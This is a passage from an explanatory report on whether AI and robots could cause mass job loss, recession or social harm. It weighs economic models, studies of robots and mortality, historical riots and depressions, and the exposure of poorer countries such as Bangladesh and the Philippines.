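In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman argues that AI would make many services cheaper, leaving customers with more money to spend on other things. A family that used to pay $2,000 a year for tax advice and insurance commissions might pay $500 and spend the other $1,500 on a holiday. Barro, another critic of Citrini's essay, notes that such spending creates jobs, although often in different industries from the ones that lost them. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht says Citrini ends the story at the layoffs and doesn't consider how cheaper services would affect demand.

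Lower prices help less if people are in debt. If a worker's pay and all prices fell by half, she could buy the same food as before, but her mortgage payment would take twice the share of her income. Krugman accepts that AI could cause a recession if the people who lost income were heavily in debt, because they would have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. But he sees no evidence that the likely losers owe that much. Citrini tries to show that they do with its mortgage story, but doesn't compare their cuts with what the winners would spend.

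#### Owners and investors

Whether the winners would spend enough depends partly on what they still want. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that rapid progress would produce such attractive new products that people would spend their money rather than hold on to it. The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes the opposite case, in which income moves to rich owners who already have enough of most products and won't buy more however far prices fall.

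The available data suggest that owners spend only a little of each extra dollar of wealth. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that Americans spend 2.7 cents more a year for every extra dollar their shares are worth. But share values can rise so much that the total extra spending is large. By the same estimate, rising share prices caused about half of the growth in American consumption in 2025.

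Suppose automation moves $400 billion a year from wages to profits and displaced workers spend $360 billion less. If shares are worth 20 times annual profits, shareholders become $8 trillion richer. If they spend an extra 2.7 cents a year for each dollar of added wealth, their spending rises by $216 billion a year, which replaces 60 per cent of what the workers stopped spending. Investment or government spending would have to replace the other $144 billion.

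Investment has been strong so far. In February 2026 Citadel Securities put AI investment at $650 billion, or 2 per cent of American national income, and thought building data centres was raising construction employment. But much of the equipment comes from abroad, as Econbrowser points out, so part of this money supports workers in other countries, though it isn't lost to the world economy.

The opposite danger is that AI disappoints. The Economic Policy Institute's *The next recession* says that AI investment alone is driving American growth and warns that a recession could come quickly if that investment falters. Michael Barr, another governor of the US central bank, said in a speech that if AI disappoints, the main risk would shift from jobs to the financial system (Fortune, 2026). Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, agrees that AI-driven spending is fragile but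 sees little evidence that the debts behind it endanger the whole economy. Econbrowser estimates that falling share prices alone would slow growth but not end it, although a panic could do more damage.

A bust of this kind would remove some of the spending that is supposed to replace wages. But if investors gave up on AI because it didn't work well enough, most people would still have their jobs. The worst case is that AI replaces many workers and share prices then fall because companies have lost their customers.

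In Britain, from about 1790 to 1830, output per worker rose quickly but real wages barely moved. The economist Robert Allen named this period *Engels' pause*, after Friedrich Engels, who described it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the analyst Paul Kedrosky raised it as a possible argument in Citrini's favour. It supports the worry that workers may gain nothing from a new technology for decades. But the British economy kept growing, which counts against a collapse. The period is weaker evidence about what would happen if wages fell sharply, since most British workers still had wages to spend.

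### Replacing income, as in 2020

A government can stop the spiral directly by giving people money. According to the Noahpinion blog's reply to Citrini, a crash caused by AI is unlikely and the remedy is already known.

The Covid-19 pandemic is the best recent precedent. American unemployment rose to nearly 15 per cent in April 2020, and wages fell sharply. Total household income after tax still rose that month, because Congress sent most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. The federal deficit for the year reached about 15 per cent of national income, and the government had no trouble borrowing the money.

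Replacing wages permanently would be harder. American workers receive about 56 per cent of national income. If they lost a fifth of their pay, replacing the lost pay in full would cost about 11 per cent of national income. This is less than the 2020 deficit, but the government would have to pay it every year. If workers lost four-fifths of their pay, the cost would be 45 per cent. No government could borrow that much indefinitely, so the government would have to tax the people who own the machines.

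Political agreement could also be harder to reach than it was during the pandemic. Citrini points out that everyone understood the pandemic spending to be temporary, and in its scenario, politicians argue over who should pay while the economy gets worse. Sudden mass layoffs might produce quick agreement, as the pandemic did, but a slow decline in hiring might not.

In one way, it would be easier to support workers replaced by robots than it was to support workers in 2020. During the pandemic, people received money while many factories and shops were closed, and prices later rose quickly. If robots replaced workers, factories would keep running, so people would have more goods to buy with the payments.

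### What would have to fail

For lost wages to cause a global depression, most of these things would have to happen in several large economies at about the same time:

- Companies replace workers much faster than other employers hire them.
- The people who receive the money saved on wages spend little of it, and few companies want to borrow it to invest.
- Lower prices don't raise other people's spending enough, perhaps because households are struggling to repay debts.
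- Central banks can't cut interest rates far enough, or won't because inflation is already high.
- Governments fail to replace the lost income for years.

Citadel Securities thinks a lasting fall in demand would also require machines to replace nearly all workers and computing power to grow without limit. It expects that if companies tried to automate office work very quickly, computing would become so expensive that people would be cheaper for some tasks. Local politics may also slow the growth of computing power. Cameron reports that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in 2026.

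In Fornaro and Wolf's example, moving 3 per cent of national income from workers to owners was enough to cause a recession, which suggests that one could happen with much less than near-total automation. But a depression is far worse than a 7 per cent fall in production. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, in a crisis that also helped the Nazis take power in Germany. For that to happen again, governments and central banks would have to stand by through several years of obvious collapse. They reacted within weeks in 2020, so a long global depression seems unlikely, though a severe recession is quite possible.

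Capable robots would make a lack of demand even less likely. If a robot could pay for itself within months, as Binder and Forethought calculate, owners would want to invest nearly everything they had in factories, mines and power stations. The spiral is a greater danger in the years when AI can replace many office workers but robots can't yet do most physical work, since owners would have fewer profitable things to build. After that, production could boom even while people without capital lost their incomes.

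## Could mass job loss lead to deaths, unrest or failing states?

No country has yet lost most of its wages while machines kept producing, so the best evidence of the social effects comes from smaller shocks, in which machines or foreign competition eliminated one kind of work. Some of these shocks led to early deaths, riots and support for radical parties. The damage was much worse where people had little help and no other work.

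### Deaths and families

Middle-aged Americans died at higher rates where local industries adopted more robots. *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) compared death rates in areas with different exposure to robots between 1993 and 2007. Penn LDI, a health research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that each extra robot per thousand workers raised the death rate among people aged 45 to 54 by eight per 100,000 for men and four per 100,000 for women. Drug overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease all contributed, though not equally in every group.

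The same researchers estimate that robots account for 12 per cent of the rise in overdose deaths over those years (Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien, in *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*). The effect was larger in states where doctors prescribed fewer opioids, so it doesn't seem to depend on easy access to prescription painkillers.

*Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) used a different method and found a similar result. Opioid deaths rose in counties that lost a car plant, compared with counties whose plants stayed open. *Industrial Robots, Workers Safety and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues) found more deaths from drugs and alcohol in areas with more robots, but also fewer injuries at work.

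These findings don't contradict the fall in American death rates after 2008, which mostly benefited older people, whereas robots harmed people of working age.

Robots caused fewer overdose deaths in states with generous Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and in counties with strong social ties. These places differ from others in many ways, so the evidence that Medicaid and social ties reduced deaths is weaker than the evidence linking robots to deaths.

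Competition from imports also affected families. In *When Work Disappears*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019) studied 722 American local labour markets between 1990 and 2014, when Chinese imports were growing quickly. Like the researchers who studied robots and jobs, they used data from other rich countries to isolate the effect of these imports. The table shows what happened when China's share of the market for an area's products rose by one percentage point, about the average rise per decade.

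| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–39 working in manufacturing | 1.1 percentage points fewer |
| Women aged 18–39 who are married | 1.0 percentage point fewer |
| Births per 1,000 women aged 20–39 | 1.5 fewer |
| Children living in poverty | 0.6 percentage points more |
| Extra deaths among men aged 20–39, compared with women | 64 more per 100,000 over a decade |

Young men lost more work than young women did, and more of them ended up neither working nor studying. Women who lost work mostly went back to school. The extra male deaths came mainly from drugs and alcohol, HIV, and probably homicide.

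Imports may be more damaging than robots in one respect. Italo Colantone, an economist at Bocconi University, points out that foreign competition ruined whole industrial districts, whereas companies that adopt robots tend to succeed. A government can tax those companies to help the workers they replace.

### The riots of 1830

In August 1830 farm workers in Kent began a wave of arson, looting and machine-breaking that spread to 45 counties. It included more than 3,000 incidents and was the largest wave of unrest in English history. One of the main targets was the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-driven machine let one worker do the work of five.

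*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had these machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a machine and 13.6 per cent of those without.

That comparison alone doesn't show that the machines caused riots. For example, farmers might have avoided buying them where workers were already angry. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soil. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, although they had been no calmer in earlier decades.

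The machines were still only one cause of the riots. Others were a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half, probably because workers could leave for work in the towns. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals, because labourers who had already lost their animals were more desperate when they lost their wages too.

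The British state easily survived the riots. The army suppressed them, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Two years later Parliament gave more men the vote, and Caprettini and Voth cite research that links this reform to the riots. They conclude that fast job losses concentrated in one region can quickly lead to violence, but add that unrest from technological unemployment has been rare so far.

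### Robots and radical parties

Modern workers who are at risk from robots have mostly responded by voting differently. A person's current job doesn't reliably show whether they are at risk, because a car worker who lost his job to a robot may now be a cleaner. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) therefore estimated what job each person would probably have had in the early 1990s, given their age, sex, education and region. They combined this with how easily machines can do that job and how quickly the country was adding robots.

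Across 13 western European countries, people at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th, a large difference given that these parties averaged only about 5 per cent. More exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy. Support for the radical left rose too, but by less (Dolan, 2022, *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*). Piero Stanig, one of the researchers, suspects that the decline of trade unions helps to explain why the right gained more. He also warns against treating automation as the only or main cause of the radical right's success.

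Voting for a radical party is an ordinary part of democratic politics. It would contribute to a catastrophe only if the party went on to dismantle elections or start a war, and the study doesn't measure what parties did in office.

Welfare policy also seems to affect this reaction. *Does automation increase support for the far right?*, a review by Jacobs, Tasin and Mannan (2024), describes research in which rising unemployment increased support for the far right in European countries with weak benefits and job protection, but not in those where both were strong.

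### Sixty years of slow wages

The longest precedent for workers missing out on growth is Engels' pause in early industrial Britain. Output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent, according to estimates used by Robert Allen and quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019). In *Engels' pause* (2009), Allen found that the profit rate doubled and owners of capital took a growing share of national income. Wages began to keep pace with output only after the middle of the nineteenth century.

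Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes part of this. He agrees that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output, but finds that their share of national income barely changed. Both can be true if the goods workers make fall in price relative to the goods they buy. Suppose a weaver receives half the value of her cloth. If she weaves twice as much, the price of cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same, she still receives half the value, but her pay buys no more bread.

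If Crafts is right, the period is a poor example of machines moving income from workers to owners. Either way, the British state survived two generations of very slow wage growth, though very few workers could vote then.

### Why some democracies survived the Depression

The Great Depression was a larger shock and hit many countries at once. By early 1932 about six million Germans were out of work, nearly a third of the workforce. The Nazi party won 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 37.3 per cent in July 1932, and Hitler became chancellor six months later. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, yet the United States remained a democracy, as did Britain and Sweden.

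Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke studied 171 elections in 28 countries for *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (2013). They found that a single bad year for the economy did little for far-right parties, but a slump lasting years helped them considerably. It helped them most in countries that had little experience of democracy, already had a far-right party in parliament, or gave seats to parties with a small share of the vote. Agnes Cornell, Jørgen Møller and Svend-Erik Skaaning likewise conclude in *Democratic Stability in an Age of Crisis* (2020) that democracies were more likely to survive if they were older and had strong parties and civic associations.

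Government policy also mattered. In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2021), Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues found that the Nazis gained more votes in German districts where spending cuts and tax rises hurt people more. A government that responded to mass job loss by balancing its budget might therefore increase the political danger.

The Depression did not directly kill people on a large scale in the United States. José Tapia Granados and Ana Diez Roux found in *Life and Death during the Great Depression* (2009) that suicides rose between 1930 and 1933, but death rates fell at almost every age. The Depression contributed to mass death through its political effects. Without it, the Nazis might never have taken power, and the Second World War killed more than 60 million people. The war had many other causes, so only part of its toll can be attributed to the Depression.

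The German state kept control of its territory, so it did not fail in that sense. It became far more powerful, and its leaders used that power to kill. For rich countries with strong institutions, a violent or repressive government may be a more realistic danger than one that stops working.

### Losing a job without losing the money

A government could replace lost wages, but the payments might not replace the respect and sense of purpose that people get from work. Most studies of job loss can't separate the harm of losing income from the harm of losing work, because people lose both at once.

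Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the effects of work and income in an experiment in a refugee camp in Bangladesh, described in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022). They offered some of 745 Rohingya refugees paid work and gave others about the same amount of money without work. The work improved people's mental well-being, but the money alone did not. When later offered the choice, two-thirds of the workers were willing to give up a cash payment and work for nothing. People in the camp had very little else to do, so work may matter less to someone with friends, hobbies and a free choice of how to spend the day.

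Part of the harm of unemployment comes from other people's expectations. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired. They had no job before or after, and their income hardly changed, but nobody expects a pensioner to work. If most people stopped working, unemployment might carry much less shame, though people might still need something useful to do.

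Jacobs and colleagues describe research by Thomas Kurer on how workers in routine jobs voted in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. Those who kept their jobs were more likely to turn to the populist right, while those who lost or left them were more likely not to vote. The people who moved right still had their wages, which suggests that they feared losing their social position. Unemployed Germans in the 1930s didn't turn to the Nazis in especially large numbers either. Gary King and colleagues found in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (2008) that the party did better among people such as shopkeepers, who had become poorer but were unlikely to be unemployed.

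Anelli and colleagues found that exposure to robots increased support for the radical right even after they took people's sense of threatened status into account, so status does not fully explain the effect.

The marriage results are harder to interpret. The share of young women who were married fell by 3.6 percentage points when imports hit industries that mostly employed men, but rose by 2.0 points when imports hit industries that mostly employed women. Families lost income in both cases, so lost income can't be the only cause. The pattern might reflect men's loss of status, but a woman who earns less also has more to gain financially from a husband's wage. Autor and colleagues can't tell whether it matters more that men fell behind women or that men became poorer.

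### From one region to the whole world

These local effects may not scale up to a global shock. If they did, and each robot per thousand workers led to eight extra deaths per 100,000 men and four per 100,000 women, then installing 100 robots per thousand workers worldwide would raise death rates by 800 per 100,000 for men and 400 for women. The world has roughly 900 million people aged 45 to 54, so about 5.4 million more of them would die each year. Within two years, the total would pass the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic count as a global catastrophe.

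The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The same kind of calculation gives too many riots for 1830. Caprettini and Voth's soil method implies about 6.4 extra riots for each threshing machine, and they found about 600 machines. That makes more than 3,800 riots, but their data contain only about 3,000. Their sources missed most of the machines. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had ever appeared in an advertisement for one. The estimate for each machine they found therefore also includes the effect of several they missed.

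Even with perfect data, these methods measure only the difference between places. Suppose robots arrive and deaths rise by ten in a heavily exposed town and by four in a lightly exposed one. Researchers using this comparison would attribute six deaths to robots. That is too few if robots also caused the other four by lowering wages across the country, and too many if cheaper goods from robot factories saved five lives in each town. The European voting studies have the same limit. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) compares regions within the same country at the same election, which leaves out anything that shifted votes across the whole country.

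The imagined shock is also about 100 times larger than the one behind the estimate, because American companies added only about one robot per thousand workers in that period. Nobody knows whether the effect stays proportional at that scale. Overdoses might level off once the people most at risk had died, or the harm might suddenly grow if cities could no longer pay for hospitals and police.

When one town loses its factory, its young people can move away and taxpayers elsewhere pay for its residents' benefits. If every region lost its jobs at once, there would be nowhere better to move to and fewer taxpayers to help. But a crisis that affects everyone gets far more attention. Congress sent money to most American adults in 2020, which it had never done for Detroit's residents when the city lost jobs. A simultaneous shock could therefore do less harm per person than a local one, or much more,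 depending on how governments responded.

Post-Soviet Russia shows how deadly a nationwide shock can be. Male life expectancy fell by more than six years between 1989 and 1994. Tamara Men and colleagues estimated in the *BMJ* in 2003 that if death rates had stayed at their 1991 level, 2.5 to 3 million fewer Russian adults would have died in middle age over the following decade. In *Autopsy on an Empire* (2005), Elizabeth Brainerd and David Cutler attribute the rise in deaths mainly to alcohol and to stress about the future, and find little sign that material poverty or worse health care explains it. That supports the view that losing one's place in society can kill, even without hunger. However, Russia is an imperfect comparison for automation, because its political system also collapsed and its production fell steeply, whereas robots would raise production.

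There is little evidence that job losses alone make states fail. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), by Jack Goldstone and colleagues, describes a model that could identify more than 80 per cent of civil wars and collapses of government two years ahead. It used only four factors: the type of government, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and discrimination by the state. Unemployment wasn't one of them. The model would rate a rich, stable country with mass unemployment as fairly safe, but no country in its data had lost most of its wages while staying rich.

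Hunger would be the most direct way for lost wages to kill millions, even without a food shortage. Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below its average for the previous five years, yet perhaps 3 million people died. Wartime spending had raised the price of rice faster than farm labourers' wages. Other scholars think the harvest was worse than Sen believed, but few doubt that the poorest died because they couldn't pay for food. Sen later argued that famines don't happen in working democracies, because elections and a free press give governments a strong incentive to prevent them.

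## Would poorer countries be hit hardest?

Machines can eliminate jobs in countries that never install them. When European factories mechanised textile production, workers from India to Morocco could no longer compete (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, 2019). According to the United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), there was "almost no income gap" between regions in 1800. By 1900 the industrial countries were far ahead.

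Many poorer countries have grown by selling cheap labour. Their people sew clothes, assemble cars, answer phones or go abroad to work. If AI and robots undercut that labour, the profits would go to the machines' owners, most of them in other countries. The disruption could therefore become global even if nearly all the robots were in China and a few rich countries.

### How robots could draw money away from poor countries

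Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) model this in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* In their model, output per person is 15 times higher in a rich country than in a poor one, roughly the gap between the United States and low-income countries. Both countries can use the same "robots", meaning any technology that can replace workers, and workers can't migrate. The researchers then make robots twice as productive in both countries.

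The rich country starts with many more robots, because a company saves more by replacing a high-paid worker than a low-paid one. In the model, the ratio of robots per worker between the two countries equals the ratio of their wages raised to the power σ, which measures how easily robots can replace people. If wages are ten times higher in the rich country, it has 100 times as many robots per worker when σ is 2, and 1,000 times as many when σ is 3. Better robots therefore help the rich country much more. With σ at 3, its output per person eventually rises by about 39 per cent, and the poor country falls further behind.

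Investment then moves to the rich country, because financing robots there earns more than buying looms in the poor country. The poor country's stock of ordinary equipment shrinks, and its output falls for a time. Wages drop in both countries at first, but further in the poor one, where they also take longer to recover. If the poor country stops money from leaving, it avoids most of this slump, but its savers miss out on the high returns abroad.

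In this version of the model, both countries end up richer than they started. But the poor country can lose permanently if robots replace only less-skilled workers and the country specialises in goods those workers make. Robots make these goods cheaper, so the country can buy less with its exports. A country that sells shirts at $10 each needs to sell 100 to buy a $1,000 machine. If the price falls to $7, it needs to sell 143.

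Alonso and colleagues note that this price effect would reverse if robots replaced skilled workers instead. So if AI takes over office work years before robots can do most physical work, countries that export manual work could gain for a while, because the services they buy from rich countries would get cheaper. The losses would come later, once robots can do that physical work too.

Like Korinek and Suh's simulations, the model treats each country as one household. In reality, only a few people in the poor country have savings to invest, and they would receive most of the interest from financing robots abroad. The model also considers only a doubling of robot productivity, which is a far smaller change than full automation, so it is a better guide to who would lose than to how much they would lose.

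In practice, robots tend to be more common where wages are higher. Across 43 countries in 2010, a country with twice the wages of another had about three times as many industrial robots per factory worker. China is a partial exception. Middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5 per cent in 2010 to almost 24 per cent in 2016, largely because of China. Marciniak reports that China accounted for 54 per cent of new installations in 2024.

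A newer IMF paper, *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026), models Asian economies and finds a similar result. In its model, richer countries adopt AI first and grow immediately, while poorer countries adopt it late and at first grow more slowly because borrowing becomes more expensive. The paper describes this divergence as temporary, though it could last a long time.

### American robots and Mexican jobs

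Mexico is a good place to look for such effects because its factories assemble many goods for the United States. Some areas of Mexico made products that American companies were starting to make with robots. *Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) compared these areas with areas that made other things. Between 1990 and 2015, American robots eliminated about 270,000 jobs in Mexico, roughly half a per cent of its employment. Poorly educated machine operators lost the most. Exports and the number of exporting factories fell by similar proportions, which suggests that production moved back to the United States or never left.

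An American company could put its robots in Mexico, but it has reasons to keep them at home. Installing a robot adds 40 to 150 per cent to its price, and engineers who can do this work are easier to find in the United States. Low wages also matter less once a factory needs few workers, so the company has less reason to locate far from its customers.

Artuc and colleagues used tax records of each area's exports from 2004 to 2014. They also found that American robots reduced Mexican exports, but they found no overall loss of jobs. Factory jobs fell in areas where machines could easily do the work and rose elsewhere. Where Mexican companies installed robots themselves, people lost formal jobs and became street vendors, day labourers or helpers in family businesses. Few people in a poor country can afford to be unemployed, so automation may push them into worse jobs without raising the unemployment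 rate much.

Faber also cites research across many countries, which found that using more robots led rich countries to import more from poorer ones, probably because growing factories need more parts and materials. That result did not hold for the United States. The Mexican evidence is therefore mainly a warning for countries that assemble goods for one rich neighbour.

### Fewer factories to grow with

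Nearly every country that became rich in the last two centuries first moved large numbers of people from farms into factories. The share of people in factory work normally rises as a country develops, then falls as people move into services. *Premature Deindustrialization* (Rodrik, 2015) found that this share now peaks at much lower incomes. In Britain, Sweden and Italy, it peaked when average income was about $14,000 a year, in 1990 dollars. India and many African countries seem to have peaked at about $700.

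Rodrik thinks trade explains more of the early decline of manufacturing in poorer countries than their own technology does. A shirt maker in a small country has to accept the world price. If factories abroad become more efficient, that price falls, and the shirt maker may have to close even if nothing about the business has changed. Robots could have the same effect on more products. But Asian countries and others that were good at exporting manufactured goods largely avoided this decline, so it isn't inevitable.

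A poor country without factories has few ways to productively employ millions of people with little schooling. Software and finance pay well but need educated workers, while street trading and domestic work seldom become more productive. Fewer children die as countries get richer, so decades of stagnation could lead to many deaths, even if it never looked like a crisis. Rodrik also suggests, though he calls this speculation, that countries without a large industrial workforce may find it harder to build stable democracies, since unions and workers' parties helped to build democracy in Europe.

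### Call centres

Outsourced office work could have been another way for poor countries to grow. But these jobs will probably be the first to go, because AI can replace a call-centre worker without robots, factories or shipping.

The Philippines is the clearest test. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, earned $40 billion and was still hiring, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). But in July 2026 the industry's association lowered its forecast, and it now expects 1.85 to 2.14 million workers in 2028, down from an earlier target of 2.5 million (IBPAP, 2026). Revenue rises in every case. In the worst one, the industry would earn about 8 per cent more than in 2025 with nearly 3 per cent fewer people.

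The old target would have required jobs to grow by 9.6 per cent a year, so The Straits Times sees the cut partly as a correction of excessive optimism. American politicians are also trying to bring call centres home, which could reduce hiring regardless of what AI can do. Layoffs are hard to count, too. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) explains that Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status", without work but not formally dismissed, for up to six months. One company allegedly did this to at least 1,500 people, though former employees blamed the loss of a client rather than AI.

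The signs are stronger in South Asia. After ChatGPT came out, job advertisements for call-centre agents fell by 24 per cent relative to those for machine operators, according to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* A separate World Bank presentation (2026) reports that outsourcing companies there adopted AI quickly while their exports surged and younger, fairly skilled workers lost jobs. Rising exports could therefore mask falling employment in the industry. The region is already short of jobs. Kumar (2025), in *South Asia well positioned to take advantage of new trade trends, AI*, cites World Bank figures showing that about 16 million people enter its labour market each year and only about 10 million find work.

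### When wages are 55 cents an hour

Physical work in poor countries is much better protected from automation because wages there are so low. Bangladesh's minimum wage for garment workers, set in late 2023, was worth about $113 a month at the time, or roughly 55 cents an hour. Even if the $30,000 robot described earlier worked as fast as a person, it would cost about $2.50 an hour, excluding its AI, so a factory owner in Dhaka would have no reason to buy it. At $10,000, it would still cost about 80 cents an hour. Frequent power cuts and high interest rates would raise these costs further.

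Those wages might not protect the factory's orders, though. An American shop doesn't compare a robot in Dhaka with a worker in Dhaka. It compares the final price of two shirts. Suppose a shirt takes 20 minutes to sew, and freight, import duty and ordering months in advance add $1 to one made in Bangladesh. If all other costs are equal, the comparison looks like this:

| Cost per shirt sold in America | Robot in America | Worker in Bangladesh | Robot in Bangladesh |
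|---|---|---|---|
| Sewing | $0.83 | $0.18 | $0.83 |
| Freight, duty and delay | $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| **Total** | **$0.83** | **$1.18** | **$1.83** |

The Bangladeshi factory loses the order even though it is right not to buy robots. Cutting wages wouldn't help, because the imported shirt would cost more than one made domestically even if the labor were free. Bangladesh's exports could therefore fall years before robots arrived in the country.

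This depends on a robot that can sew as quickly as a person, and none can yet sew a wide range of clothes that well. Cloth stretches and slips while a machine stitches it, which makes sewing harder than folding towels. At a third of human speed, the American robot would cost $2.50 per shirt, more than the Bangladeshi worker. Adidas opened two highly automated shoe factories, in Germany and the United States, that needed about 160 workers where a typical Asian factory had more than 1,000, but it had closed both by 2020. Still, Bangladesh has much to lose, because about four million people there make clothes, which bring in more than four-fifths of the country's earnings from exported goods.

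#### Money sent home

Migrants sent about $685 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, more than those countries received in foreign investment and aid combined. In Nepal, remittances are worth about a quarter of national income. According to Newsbytes.PH's *PH urged to rethink workforce strategy as AI threatens clerical jobs* (2026), the Philippines is exposed both because AI threatens the clerical work it has invested in and because skilled workers continue to leave.

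Robots would first be worth buying where wages are high, and many migrants work in those places as builders, cleaners or carers. A Nepali builder in Qatar could therefore lose his job to a robot long before his brother in Nepal did, and the brother's family would lose the money the builder sent home. No one has measured such an effect so far, and care jobs would probably last longer than construction jobs. If wages in rich countries fell, voters there might also demand that migrants leave, including those whose jobs robots could not do.

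### Why poorer countries might do better than this

Poor countries buy goods as well as selling them, so cheaper medicines, solar panels and farm machines would help billions of people who don't compete with robots. AI could also supply expertise where it is scarcest. An AI that can diagnose illness would help a nurse in a village without a doctor more than it would help a hospital full of specialists. In one study, customer-support agents solved 15 per cent more problems an hour with AI's help, and most of them worked in the Philippines.

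Countries can also skip stages of development, as many did when they adopted mobile phones without first building landline networks. Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out. But access to a technology isn't always enough. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) recommends extra help for countries where education and skills fall below a certain threshold, including ways to make AI easier to learn and use. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), which uses another IMF model, suggests that rich countries would probably gain more even if poorer ones were better prepared.

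Large parts of these economies have little contact with machines or world markets. Kumar reports that only about 15 per cent of South Asian workers are in the modern sector. The World Bank found that most of the region's workers are insulated from AI because they farm or do low-skilled jobs, according to South Asian Herald. A family that grows its own food would still eat if exports collapsed. But it is protected largely because it is poor, and it may rely on a relative in the city to pay for school or medicine.

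Cheap Chinese robots could help or harm poorer countries. At Unitree's price of $13,500, a humanoid would cost about $1.15 an hour, and if such machines could do useful work, companies in poor countries could buy them too. That could keep factories and export earnings in the country, though not the workers' wages. But Chinese manufacturers would have the same robots, probably sooner. Some low-paid factory work moved from China to countries such as Vietnam and Bangladesh as Chinese wages rose, and with enough robots, China could keep the low-paid work it still has.

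An industrial explosion would also need enormous amounts of copper and other minerals, which could make countries such as Zambia and Chile much richer. But mines employ few people, so most citizens would benefit only if the government taxed the mines and spent the money on the public.

### Governments with little to spend

The danger for poorer countries is a sudden fall in income that their governments can't offset. A widening gap with richer countries isn't a catastrophe if the poorer ones also get richer. Low-income countries collect roughly 13 per cent of national income in tax, compared with about 34 per cent in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. If wages made up 40 per cent of a poor country's income and fell by a fifth, replacing the lost wages would cost 8 per cent of national income, or more than 60 per cent of tax revenue. The government would also need to find the people affected,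 many of whom have never appeared on a payroll.

Rich countries can borrow to cover such a gap for a year or two, as they did in 2020. Poor countries often borrow in dollars, which they can't print and have to earn from exports or receive from abroad. A country that exports goods worth $10 billion a year and owes foreign lenders $2 billion of that has $8 billion left to spend on imports. If its exports halve, it has only $3 billion left for imports, a fall of more than 60 per cent. Its currency would probably also lose value, which would make the debt harder to repay from taxes collected at home. About 3.4 billion people already live in countries whose governments spend more on interest than on either health or education.

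Sri Lanka ran out of dollars in 2022, after tax cuts, heavy borrowing and the loss of tourists during the pandemic. It couldn't pay for enough fuel or medicine, it stopped repaying its foreign debts, and protesters drove out its president. The state survived and held a peaceful election two years later, but it had help from India and the IMF. If robots cut the exports of dozens of countries at once, the same lenders would have to rescue all of them.

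A rich country whose workers lost their wages to robots could tax the robots' owners, but Bangladesh can't tax a robot factory in Ohio. Unless it found other income, it would depend on foreign governments to share the gains. Alonso and colleagues consider large-scale redistribution between countries much less plausible than redistribution within one. Rich countries gave about $212 billion in aid in 2024, which was a third of one per cent of their national income and roughly $40 for each person in the developing world outside China.

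## Could people lose political power once their labour is no longer needed?

A government that shares out the income from machines can later stop sharing it. People who live on such payments therefore need some way to make the government keep paying. Elections and courts give them some influence, and so does the government's need for people to work, pay taxes and fight.

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why rulers with total power gave some of it up. One explanation is that they needed very large armies, and offering political rights made it easier to recruit soldiers. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Wars were also expensive, and people who paid higher taxes demanded the vote in exchange. Industrial employers needed educated workers, so wealthy people had a reason to support public schools.

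Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolution was the main cause, because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. But fear seems to have mattered at times. Earl Grey, whose government gave more British men the vote two years after the riots of 1830, reportedly said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Democracy is too young, and too many things changed at once, for anyone to measure how much each cause contributed.

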